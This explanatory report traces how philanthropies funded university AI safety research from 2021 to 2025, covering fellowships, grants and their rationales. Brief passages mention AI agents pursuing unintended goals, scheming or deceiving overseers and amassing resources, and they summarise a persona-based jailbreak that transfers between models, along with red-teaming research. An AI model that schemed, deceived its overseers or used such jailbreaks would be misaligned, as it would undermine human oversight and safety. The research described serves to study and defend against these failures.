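# Philanthropic funding of academic machine-learning researchers for AI safety, 2021–2025

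## Who funded university researchers to work on AI safety, and why?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, which means making AI systems, including ones more capable than their designers, reliably try to do what their designers intend. AI companies and small non-profits do some of this research. Between 2021 and 2025, a few philanthropic funders also paid university researchers to do it, mostly PhD students and professors in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The funders offered fellowships, made grants to individual professors, invited proposals on specific topics, and contributed to a program run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research.

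### The funders

The largest of these funders was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures worked so closely that people often confuse them. Good Ventures has the money but, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, no staff. Open Philanthropy had the staff, and it acknowledged that Tuna and Moskovitz funded most of its grantmaking and covered its running costs. Open Philanthropy has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes its role for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" and gives its growing work for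 other donors as a main reason for the change. By then, it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion across all causes, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

When Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "recommended" a grant, it meant that it had advised whoever held the money to make the grant. The money was usually in a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity, from which the donor suggests grants) and sometimes at Good Ventures itself. Before each recommendation, one staff member talked to the prospective grantee and other people, wrote up the case and took it to colleagues. Open Philanthropy also warned that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals, so a professor who wanted its money had to know someone there or wait for a call for proposals.

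Academics seeking philanthropic funding for AI safety research had few alternatives to Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation and Good Ventures provided a "concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. The preferences of a few people at one organisation could therefore decide whether academics were paid to pursue a line of research.

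The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, played a smaller part but started earlier. Elon Musk gave it $10 million to pass on to researchers, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and Open Philanthropy co-funded the resulting call for proposals in 2015. The institute has since also run PhD fellowships. One of them, for research on AI governance in the United States and China, covers five years of tuition and fees, $40,000 a year for living expenses, and $10,000 for research costs. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, had opened its own call for AI safety proposals by 2025.

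### How universities pay for research

A PhD in machine learning takes around five years in the United States, and someone has to pay the student's tuition and stipend (living allowance). *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), published in October 2021, advertised a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees for up to five years. Over the full five years, the stipend alone comes to $200,000 per student. A fellowship like this stays with the student, who then depends less on what the supervisor has money to fund.

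Students without a fellowship are often paid from the grants of their supervisor, who as principal investigator leads the grant and is responsible for it. Dewey (2017), then the Open Philanthropy program officer in charge of this area, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that a grant usually pays for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students.

Universities also charge overhead, or indirect costs, a percentage added to the research budget to pay for buildings, administration and similar expenses. At a rate of 50 per cent, $100,000 of research costs the funder $150,000. The amount of overhead depends partly on whether the money is legally a gift or a contracted grant. A gift typically supports a professor's work in a broad area, with few conditions and little or no overhead. A contracted grant commits the university to a budget, a work plan and regular reports.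 NSF grants are contracted grants, so the principal investigator must report every year, and a late report delays further funding.

NSF also chooses winners differently, through peer review by other specialists. Under NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for the program it ran jointly with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, an agency officer usually sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts. They assess its intellectual merit and likely benefit to society, the officer makes a recommendation, and NSF decides. The two philanthropies could observe the review process and read the unsigned reviews, but had no vote. An investigator at Open Philanthropy could back an idea that most specialists found odd, which a peer-review panel is less likely to do because its reviewers come from the established field. However, a panel is also more likely to catch weak technical work.

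### Two ways of justifying a safety project

Funders and researchers have given two different reasons for the same kind of work. One, common in mainstream machine learning, is to make present systems more reliable. The NSF call was framed this way, so researchers who dismissed the idea of machines taking over could still apply in good faith. It covered "learning-enabled systems", meaning any system with machine-learned components, and listed healthcare, criminal justice and finance among the areas where failure would have serious consequences. NSF wanted robustness, which is a model's ability to keep behaving well on unusual or deliberately hostile inputs, but only for extreme events and unforeseen conditions. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. It also wanted models that don't report unjustified confidence under distribution shift, when the data a model meets in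 use differs from the data it learned from.

Under an existential-risk framing, a project is worth funding because advanced AI might cause human extinction or take control from people. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) uses this framing. Its section on motivations describes AI agents that develop goals nobody gave them, in a world where such agents have been given influence over economies, governments and armies. It also discusses systems far more capable than humans, for which Open Philanthropy doubted that any existing safety technique would work. Open Philanthropy called this type of misalignment speculative but still requested research on it.

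Both documents include interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. NSF wanted methods for inspecting a model's internal logic because testing from outside can miss unexpected behaviour. Open Philanthropy's interests included probes, which are small detectors that read a network's internal activity and could catch an AI doing something subtly harmful. A student could present the same probe to NSF as a monitor for a hospital's diagnostic system and to Open Philanthropy as an alarm for a scheming agent. Her experiments might still differ, because she would probably choose different test cases for each. A reader therefore can't identify a project's framing from its topic alone, and a researcher can sincerely hold both.

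### Why academics?

The funders' reasons for supporting university researchers date mostly from 2016 and 2017, when Open Philanthropy was still learning the subject, several years before the grants of 2021–2025. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, made the case for a major commitment. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative" AI, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. He wanted leading machine-learning researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks, but he believed that their field gave them little incentive to do so and that few of the people already working on the risks were mainstream AI researchers. Funding could provide that incentive and perhaps, as a result, bring the two groups closer together.

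Open Philanthropy asked 35 researchers outside its circle for a conversation to gauge their views on AI safety. It held 25 conversations, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people in private laboratories, and met fewer hard sceptics than it expected. This is weaker evidence than it looks because several prominent researchers whom staff suspected of scepticism declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not thought much about the subject.

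The plainest argument for funding university researchers was talent. Dewey told an audience in 2017 that academic machine learning already had people with the skills alignment research needed, whereas Open Philanthropy didn't know where to look for recruits in AI strategy and policy. But the technical researchers lacked a way to start. Students needed professors who could host them, professors needed students who cared about the problem, and both needed workshops where they could meet others working on it. A funder could pay for all three at once.

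Dewey expected the multiplying effect to come from students, who would start early, try many approaches and (though he put less weight on this) form a larger field over the following decades. Eight years later, Coefficient Giving still called support for PhDs and career changes one of the most effective ways to increase the number of safety researchers. It made that claim in an appeal to other donors, which cites former recipients who did important work but does not estimate additionality, meaning how much of that work would not have happened without the grants.

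Funders also wanted safety work to be credible and close to mainstream machine learning, perhaps more than they said publicly. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. It hoped that a well-financed centre at a major university would establish safety work as part of machine learning, and it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks. Karnofsky had warned that if a funder pushed research that leading figures didn't believe in, people might take the whole subject less seriously.

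Professors can criticise an AI company more freely than its employees can, but this advantage doesn't seem to have driven the original plan to fund university researchers. Of the reasons for funding them, independence from companies is the hardest to find in the early documents, and in 2017 Dewey was enthusiastic about a grant that made Open Philanthropy an active partner of OpenAI. Coefficient Giving (2025) does argue that philanthropy should fund safety work because competition leads companies to underinvest in it, but that money could go to a non-profit as easily as to a university.

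Some historical research supported the plan. In *New Report on Early Field Growth*, published on 26 April 2017, Muehlhauser (2017) described eight cases, from bioethics and American geriatrics to the conservative legal movement, and concluded that the obvious methods for building a young field often work. For an academic field, these include fellowships, professorships, centres and calls for proposals. But in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he acknowledges that he studied the cases in varying depth. None of them closely resembles machine learning in 2021, when rich companies were competing for the same graduates. The Berkeley grant came eight months before the report, while the research was still in progress.

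### The practical doubts

Karnofsky granted that building a field takes a long time, and Open Philanthropy's early expectations for its Berkeley grant were modest. It gave only a 50 per cent chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Dewey argued that PhD students already have most of the skills, so moving them into AI safety was among the fastest ways to get experts, even if powerful AI came soon. This seems right for students in the middle of a degree but applies less to new professors, who must win a post and build a group before they produce much. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was writing that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, about the length of two PhDs. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that AI had moved at an extraordinarily different speed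 ten years earlier, and that the quieter field had left more room for philanthropy.

Few university groups have the computing power to train models as large as those that companies build, and results from small models may not hold for larger ones. The 2025 call offered to pay for cloud computing and for access to the companies' own models, which suggests that the funder saw the shortage as a real obstacle. Paid access helps, but academics who want to study the strongest systems still depend on the companies that sell them. The call also offered start-up money for new academic laboratories and invited people on the faculty job market to apply, even if they might go into industry instead.

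Publication may be the bigger constraint. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where their peers review the papers, and students need those papers to get jobs. Questions about systems that don't exist yet are hard to test and therefore hard to publish. Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy's interests were "a little bit unusual and a little bit difficult to communicate about", so he preferred to spend time with professors and students before settling on a project. After an early workshop, he was pleased to see grantees exploring ideas close to their previous fields, but from an angle nearer to alignment. A sceptic could say they had only found a new way to justify funding for their existing work.

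### The main routes

Karnofsky's 2016 list already included most of what followed, including academic centres, calls for proposals and fellowships. The partnership with a government agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), was a newer idea. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for NSF to award to recipients it chose, and NSF announced $10.9 million in first awards under the program. The PhD fellowship had its first class in 2018, and Open Philanthropy estimated its cost at $1,000,000 for the 2021 class and $1,840,000 for the 2022 class. Direct grants could also be large. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Berkeley centre in 2021 with a grant that now totals $11,955,246 over five years.

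The amounts below mix awards with plans, so they don't add up to a total.

| Route | Years | Funder | Who decided | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute call (forerunner) | 2015, for three years | Future of Life Institute, mostly with Musk's money | Expert review panel | $10 million from Musk |
| Direct grants to professors and centres | 2016 onward | Open Philanthropy | Its staff | Varied; $11,955,246 for the Berkeley renewal |
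| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Classes of 2018–2022 | Open Philanthropy | Its staff | About $2.84 million for the 2021 and 2022 classes |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023–2024 | NSF, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | NSF, after peer review | $20 million planned |
| Call for AI safety research | 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Its staff | About $40 million planned, open to non-academics too |

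## How did the PhD fellowships work, and whom did they support?

Open Philanthropy chose five classes of PhD students for its Open Phil AI Fellowship from 2018 to 2022. The Future of Life Institute chose its first class of Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellows, named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in 2022. The two programs offered almost the same amount of money, and in 2022 they shared the cost of funding five students. Open Philanthropy looked for strong students who cared about where AI was heading and let them choose their topics, while the institute specified what kind of research it would fund.

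### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Besides the $40,000 stipend and tuition, a fellow received $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs. In the October 2021 call, Bergal said fellowships might be renewed after five years. The terms were slightly tighter a year earlier, when support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). A student selected in her third year would therefore get about three years of funding. Full-time PhD students in any country could apply.

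Students who already had funding were welcome too, if the program's mission and community appealed to them. These students could have finished their degrees without the fellowship, so the offer makes more sense if contact with other fellows was a large part of the benefit. Open Philanthropy planned one or two gatherings a year where fellows could learn about each other's work and meet researchers with similar interests.

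Open Philanthropy looked for students with strong academic records, technical knowledge and careful reasoning who wanted to focus their research on AI's large-scale, long-term effects. Students interested in any research topic within AI could apply, according to the UCSB GradPost notice, and fellows then had a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research was most valuable.

The numbers below come from Open Philanthropy's announcements of the 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022 classes, and from Good Ventures for 2018. The acceptance rates and costs per fellow are calculated by dividing the published figures. Where Open Philanthropy reported only a minimum number of applicants, the true acceptance rate is lower than the one shown.

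| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Estimated total cost | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | Over 180 | Under 3.9% | $1,135,000 | $162,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | Over 175 | Under 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | Over 380 | Under 2.7% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | 1.0% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not given | Not known | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

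Sources disagree on the figures in two rows. For 2018, Open Philanthropy's own list of grants gives a higher total, $1,245,000. For 2021, Good Ventures lists five fellows, $1,300,000 and "more than 397 applicants". Five is probably the right number of fellows, since Open Philanthropy's announcement gives the number as four but profiles five. A fellow added late would explain the mismatch, and the extra $300,000 is roughly what one more fellow might cost. With five fellows, the acceptance rate rises to about 1.3 per cent and the cost per fellow to $260,000.

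The fellowship became much harder to get, with about one applicant in 22 succeeding in 2019 and about one in 80 in 2021. Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020 and then held steady, but the 2021 class was half the size of the 2020 class. Open Philanthropy may have found fewer applicants it considered promising, or wanted to spend less. The low acceptance rate is also weak evidence of how many people wanted to work on safety, because a generous fellowship open to every topic in AI will attract many students who mainly want the funding.

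The cost per fellow is surprisingly low. Under the 2020 and 2021 terms, five years of stipend and research money came to $250,000 before tuition, but only the 2019 class clearly averaged more than that, so many fellows must have received less than the full package. Some were well into their degrees when they won, and others studied in Europe, where tuition is often lower. The 2022 average is also lower because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows. If all eleven cost the same, Open Philanthropy paid for the equivalent of eight and a half fellows, at about $216,000 each.

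The money went to a few universities. Of the 34 fellows whom Open Philanthropy profiled in the classes of 2019 to 2022, 21 were studying or about to study at Berkeley or Stanford. The 2022 class was the most international, with five of its eleven members at European universities.

There was no class of 2023, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a reason. Students could still ask it to pay for a degree through its *Career Development and Transition Funding*. Its examples of suitable applicants included a final-year undergraduate who wanted a master's or PhD in machine learning to help reduce risks from advanced AI. Fellows had needed a serious interest in AI's long-term effects, but reducing AI risk didn't have to be their reason for doing the degree.

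### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* have terms similar to Open Phil's. The institute covers tuition and fees for five years, and provides a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada and a $10,000 fund for research costs. It may extend the funding beyond five years, and it invites fellows to events with other researchers. It also refunds short-listed candidates' application fees for up to five PhD programs, a small sum that reaches students before they have chosen a university or a supervisor.

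The institute was stricter than Open Philanthropy about whether applicants needed the money. New students had to plan to work on "AI existential safety". Existing PhD students qualified if they would not otherwise have funding to work on it. This requirement is a weak test of additionality, because a funder can't easily check what a student would have done without the award.

| Class | Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellows |
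|---|---|
| 2022 | Usman Anwar, Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan, Johannes Treutlein |
| 2023 | Caspar Oesterheld, Kayo Yin |
| 2024 | Luke Bailey, Angira Sharma |
| 2025 | Samyak Jain, Jared Moore |

Yawen Duan is missing from this table because the Future of Life Institute's listing for him has changed. An earlier version of its list had him at Cambridge in the class of 2023. The current version has him at Oxford in the class of 2026, alongside Joie Zhang and Lisa Thiergart.

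The program's first class, with eight fellows, was its largest. In *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential risk program*, a thank-you post to the institute, one reviewer describes most of the applications they read as outstanding and concludes that the institute could fund more students without lowering its standards. The reviewer also noticed that most of these applications came from a handful of universities. The results fit that pattern, as six of the fourteen fellows in the table went to Berkeley.

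### What counts as existential safety

The institute defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example through extinction. Its definition of existential safety research covers two kinds of work. The first is analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, and of which research could make one less likely. The second is technical research that could, if successful, help reduce the risk from very powerful AI to extremely low levels.

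For example, a student could write down a set of technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce the risk, or argue that an existing set is misguided. She could look for measurable properties that make a system more or less dangerous, or for ways to give AI systems objectives that don't reward them for deceiving their overseers or amassing resources. She could also work on protecting advanced AI from cyberattack, or build benchmarks that make these problems easier for other people to work on.

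Interpretability and verification (proving that a system meets a specification) qualify only to the extent that they help people judge whether a system's future behaviour could cause an existential catastrophe in situations that may differ from those already studied. A student who explains why an image classifier confuses huskies with wolves would not meet the definition unless she also connected her method to a system whose failure could be catastrophic.

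Two kinds of work do not automatically qualify. The institute's examples of the first are preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles and stopping racial discrimination by systems that predict reoffending, which it calls valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. The second is making AI more competent in general, for example by improving generative models (which produce text, images or other data) or building agents that can pursue objectives with information about only part of their surroundings.

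Both kinds can still qualify if they belong to a coherent plan for generalising the work and using it to minimise existential risk. Under this exception, the institute judges a project's purpose more than its subject, so an applicant with an ordinary machine-learning topic and a persuasive plan can get through. A good reviewer will notice a plan added just for the application. But a student who has read the relevant papers will write a better plan than one who hasn't, which favours people already in the AI safety community.

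### Promise against a written definition

Several Open Philanthropy fellows would have struggled to meet the institute's definition. Jared Quincy Davis, chosen in 2021, was working on the computing and memory problems that arise in learning how complex systems change over time. He hoped that advances in AI would speed up technological progress. Under the institute's definition, his work looks like making AI more competent. Meena Jagadeesan, from the same class, studied the incentives that decision-making systems create and how to keep multi-stage systems fair, which is close to the institute's example about reoffending. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had funded Aidan Gomez's PhD at Oxford, where he worked on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Any of the three could have written a plan connecting their work to existential risk,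 but Open Philanthropy didn't require one.

Catherine, a member of its technical AI team (probably Catherine Olsson, who helped choose the 2020 class), wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". The person she was correcting replied that the justification for funding them must then be quite different. That seems right. If most fellows don't work on safety, the fellowship is a bet that some very good researchers will turn to it later, or will at least take it seriously once they have students and influence of their own. Any benefit would come slowly, and it would be hard to measure because nobody knows what the same people would have done without the award.

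A written definition gives the funder something to check when selecting fellows, but it excludes the people Open Philanthropy was trying to reach, talented students who are undecided about existential risk and won't claim otherwise on a form. It also relies on the institute's current view of which research could prevent a catastrophe. A student can qualify by arguing that an existing research agenda is misguided, but she still has to accept existential risk as the subject of debate.

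In 2022 the two methods often led to the same choices. Five of the institute's eight fellows that year (Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein) were also Open Philanthropy fellows. Open Philanthropy called them Buterin "postdoctoral" fellows, which must be a mistake, since all five were starting or doing PhDs.

The overlap makes it harder to say that Open Philanthropy itself was moving towards alignment. Its short profiles of the fellows used some form of the word "align" to describe work on aligning AI with human values or wishes for one out of eight fellows in 2019, one out of ten in 2020, one out of five in 2021 and six out of eleven in 2022. But four of those last six were shared with the institute. Of the six fellows whom Open Philanthropy funded alone in 2022, only Cassidy Laidlaw and Lauro Langosco had profiles describing such work, hardly more than in 2021. A third, Qian Huang, wanted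 to align machine reasoning with human reasoning, which is a different aim. Counting a word in short biographies is a crude method. It misses Adam Gleave, for instance, who was working on how machines can learn human values but whose profile didn't use the word.

The 2022 class also included people who already had ties to AI safety research. Chen and Langosco had interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy had helped launch. Jenner had done research with the center, and Laidlaw was a student of its leader, Stuart Russell. A funder would hope to see such ties if its earlier grants were building a field, but they make the fellowship's own effect harder to measure, because these four had discovered AI safety before they applied.

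### What the fellows worked on

Gleave was in the fifth year of his PhD at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2022. He studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and how such systems behave in conditions unlike their training. His best-known result concerns what he called adversarial policies. In a contest between two trained agents, one can make the other fail by behaving in a way that looks random. It exploits a gap in what its opponent has learned, so it doesn't have to play well in any ordinary sense. By 2022 he was investigating whether systems that outperform humans within a narrow domain have a similar weakness. If they do, excellent average performance is poor evidence that a system will perform well against an unusual opponent. He had also developed a way to measure the distance between reward functions, the rules by which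 a system scores outcomes, so that researchers could check whether a machine had learned the right one. He did all of this before the fellowship, so it illustrates the kind of researcher Open Philanthropy chose but not the effect of its funding.

The same caution applies to Maksym Andriushchenko, a student at the Swiss university EPFL in the same class. He had co-developed RobustBench, a standardised benchmark for comparing robustness defences, and other people had already used his work on fingerprinting images to help establish whether content is authentic. Both are useful contributions to mainstream machine learning, but a committee that cared only about existential risk might have hesitated over them.

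Tan Zhi-Xuan, a 2021 fellow at MIT, took a less common approach, drawing on philosophy and cognitive science. Tan wanted machines to infer people's goals and values from their actions, while allowing for the limits of human reasoning. If someone takes a wrong turn on the way to the station, a system that assumes perfect rationality would conclude that she wanted to go somewhere else, but one that models human error could infer that she was lost. Tan also built software to make these inferences quickly, using Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as evidence comes in.

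The clearest sign of a community among the fellows is a joint paper. Three members of the institute's 2022 class, Casper at MIT, Chen at ETH Zurich and Anwar at Cambridge, contributed to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In this standard method of training chatbots, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. The paper lists the method's weaknesses and classifies some as fundamental, meaning that better execution alone won't remove them. It is impossible to know whether the three would have worked together without the fellowship, but they were studying in three different countries.

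Casper also worked on deliberately finding failures. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) is about red teaming, or attacking a system to expose its faults, when the attackers start without a ready-made test for the bad behaviour. Another 2023 paper presents a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. It steers the model into a persona, needs no access to the model's internal workings, and transfers from one model to others. Duan contributed to a broad survey of alignment research in 2023.

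Jin has the most papers on the Future of Life Institute's list of results from the program, with 11 of the 15 listed under her laboratory's name. The institute lists none for most fellows, so the list is not a full record of their publications. The institute also counts results generously. One of Jin's papers, on how well language models capture human judgements about when to make moral exceptions, appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022, the year of her award, so she had probably done much of the work before the money arrived.

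When she became a fellow, Jin was using causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to make language models more robust and easier to explain. One of her laboratory's later papers reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where all players benefit from a common pot whether or not they contribute. Another finds that a single direction in a model's internal activity governs the balance between reasoning and memorisation, which suggests that researchers could monitor or adjust that balance from inside the model. Others examine how further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The laboratory has also published papers on political bias and on how content moderation differs between countries, which are worthwhile subjects but not obviously connected with human extinction. The institute's definition determined who was selected, but it seems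 to have had less influence on what fellows worked on afterwards.

Jin is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. She is the only fellow for whom the institute lists a later job, and Open Philanthropy's profiles describe its fellows only as they were when selected. So the funders' accounts contain one clear example of the outcome Dewey had hoped for, a student who becomes a professor and trains others. They don't show how many fellows went to AI companies instead.

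### The pledge and the pause

Under the institute's current terms, anyone who wins a Buterin fellowship must confirm that they know it considers it a net harm to humanity for a fellow to join certain AI companies, even to work on a safety team. These are companies that are racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

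Fellows may still take these jobs, but they pledge that if they join such a company within two years of completing the fellowship, they will donate half of their gross pay every month, including half of any bonuses or stock options, to a charity that they and the institute both accept. Someone earning $400,000 a year in salary and stock would give away $200,000 in the first year, as much as the entire stipend for a five-year PhD. The institute doesn't say when it introduced the pledge, so the early classes may not have agreed to it.

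The two-year limit applies only to when the job starts, and the donations have no end date. Read literally, the terms would require a fellow who joined a company after 23 months to keep donating for as long as she stayed, while one who joined after 25 months would owe nothing. A student who left her PhD to join a company would arguably not have "completed" the fellowship, so she might not be bound by the promise. The published terms set no penalty for breaking the promise.

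The institute says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. Such conflicts are a real problem, because a student who expects to work at one of these companies has a reason to soften her criticism of it. A charity that pays for her training may also end up subsidising the company's recruitment. The objection to the pledge is that company safety teams can study the strongest models from the inside, which few academics can do. If the teams' work reduces the danger, the pledge discourages fellows from working where they could help most. It may also put off the best applicants, who can usually find funding with no such condition; Open Philanthropy's calls for applications, for example, didn't include one. Whether the pledge does more good than harm depends largely on whether safety teams change what their companies do, which is disputed even among people who agree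 about the size of the risk.

The Future of Life Institute closed its last round of PhD applications on 21 November 2025 and is not accepting any in the fall of 2026, explaining only that it wants to reflect on the program and reassess its direction. The institute's *Fellowships* also lists its postdoctoral awards and its fellowships in US-China AI governance as paused, and gives no date for reopening. A student starting to look for PhD funding in autumn 2026 can therefore apply to neither of the two fellowships.

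## Which professors did Open Philanthropy fund in 2021 and 2022, and for what?

A student on a fellowship still needs a professor with time for her subject and money for experiments. In 2021 and 2022, Open Philanthropy made grants to individual researchers chosen by its staff, most of whom studied how to keep hostile inputs from fooling machine-learning models. In October 2021 it also published a call for proposals on alignment, open to anyone. The direct grants described below total about $5.6 million, and those from the call $16.6 million. Together they supported 35 researchers at universities, one at a non-profit institute, and a few people with no institution.

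### The Berkeley precedent

The direct grants had a precedent at Berkeley. In December 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years for research led by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor there, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, a third-party copy of the funder's records. Under Open Philanthropy's description of the grant, Steinhardt could pay students to work on robustness, value learning (getting machines to infer what people want), preference aggregation (combining the wishes of people who disagree), and "other areas of machine learning", and that last phrase left most of the decisions to him. At about $370,000 a year, the grant could support several students at once. Dewey, who investigated it, had been recommending this kind of support since 2017.

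Open Philanthropy also reimbursed Steinhardt, Daniel Kang, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai $2,351 for technology costs while they studied robustness to unforeseen adversaries, meaning attacks that a model's designers had not prepared for. It believed the work would speed up progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness". Steinhardt later wrote one of the research directions in the 2021 call, and Kang, by then at the University of Illinois, received funding through the call.

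### Grants for adversarial robustness

Adversarial examples are inputs optimised to make a model fail. For example, an attacker might change the pixels of a stop sign photo so slightly that no driver would notice, but a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. A model that resists such attacks has adversarial robustness. Ordinary training lowers a model's average error on its training data, while adversarial training, the standard defence, lowers its error on the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce within some limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel.

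Twelve researchers received direct grants for work on robustness. Open Philanthropy specified no length for Aditi Raghunathan's grant, which supported her as a postdoctoral researcher, but all the others ran for three years. The details come from Open Philanthropy, except those for Robin Jia's grant, which come from Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, and Shibani Santurkar's, which come from Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*.

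| Researcher | University | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
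| Dawn Song | Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

Xie's grant dates from January 2021, and the grants to Jia, Santurkar and Raghunathan date from August 2021. The others appear to be from the same period, because they have the same purpose and, in most cases, the same investigator. Tsipras's grant is also for exactly the same amount as Santurkar's.

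The twelve grants total $5,374,413, and Madry received more than a quarter of that. Seven other professors each received between $300,000 and $331,000, or roughly $110,000 a year. That would pay for one or two students, which gave an established professor a reason to put a student on the topic but was hardly enough to reshape a whole laboratory. Schmidt and Brendel, whose grants Open Philanthropy described as support for early-career research, each received more than Song, Wagner or Kolter. This makes sense for a funder trying to build a field, because a new professor usually has fewer other grants and more years of advising students ahead.

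The choice of recipients depended on very few people. Catherine Olsson investigated at least nine of the twelve grants, four of them with Dewey and two with Nick Beckstead, a colleague. Karnofsky and Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy together from June 2021, wrote that it found most of its grants through "proactive searching and networking". In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, they list the year's main grants on AI risk but none of the robustness grants, which were a small part of the more than $400 million that Open Philanthropy recommended across all causes in 2021.

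Networking favours people the staff already know. Open Philanthropy had partly acknowledged this bias in a list of alignment topics it wrote for its fellows, warning that the papers it cited over-represented authors its staff had talked to.

### Why pay for robustness?

Open Philanthropy gave almost no public argument for these grants. It described nearly all of them as support for research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", but didn't explain how robustness research would improve safety. It published a forecast with its 2016 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI but none with the robustness grants, so there is no stated goal to judge them against.

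One can infer an argument from Open Philanthropy's definition of alignment, under which systems must "robustly" try to do what their designers intended. If a powerful system behaves well on average but very badly in one case in a million, that rare failure could be the one that matters. Random testing will probably miss it. An adversary that searches for the worst possible input is more likely to find it, and training against such an adversary might remove it. Jia's grant also covered out-of-distribution generalisation, which is performance on inputs that differ from the training data, where rare failures are most likely to occur.

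Open Philanthropy was more worried about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal than about one that fails at its task, as a classifier does when it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Methods that keep small changes to an image from causing errors may not help with the first problem, and a researcher could spend three years improving scores on image benchmarks without learning anything about goals. The methods may still transfer, because searching for the worst case applies to any system. But the case for the grants is weak here, because it depends on that transfer and Open Philanthropy asserted it without defending it.

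Open Philanthropy still kept funding this work. It gave Xie a further $114,000 for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where Open Philanthropy funded her research on adversarial examples with $343,235 over three years. It also gave $575,000 for robustness research led by Matthias Bethge at Tübingen, which brought that university's total to $1,465,000, slightly more than Madry's grant at MIT.

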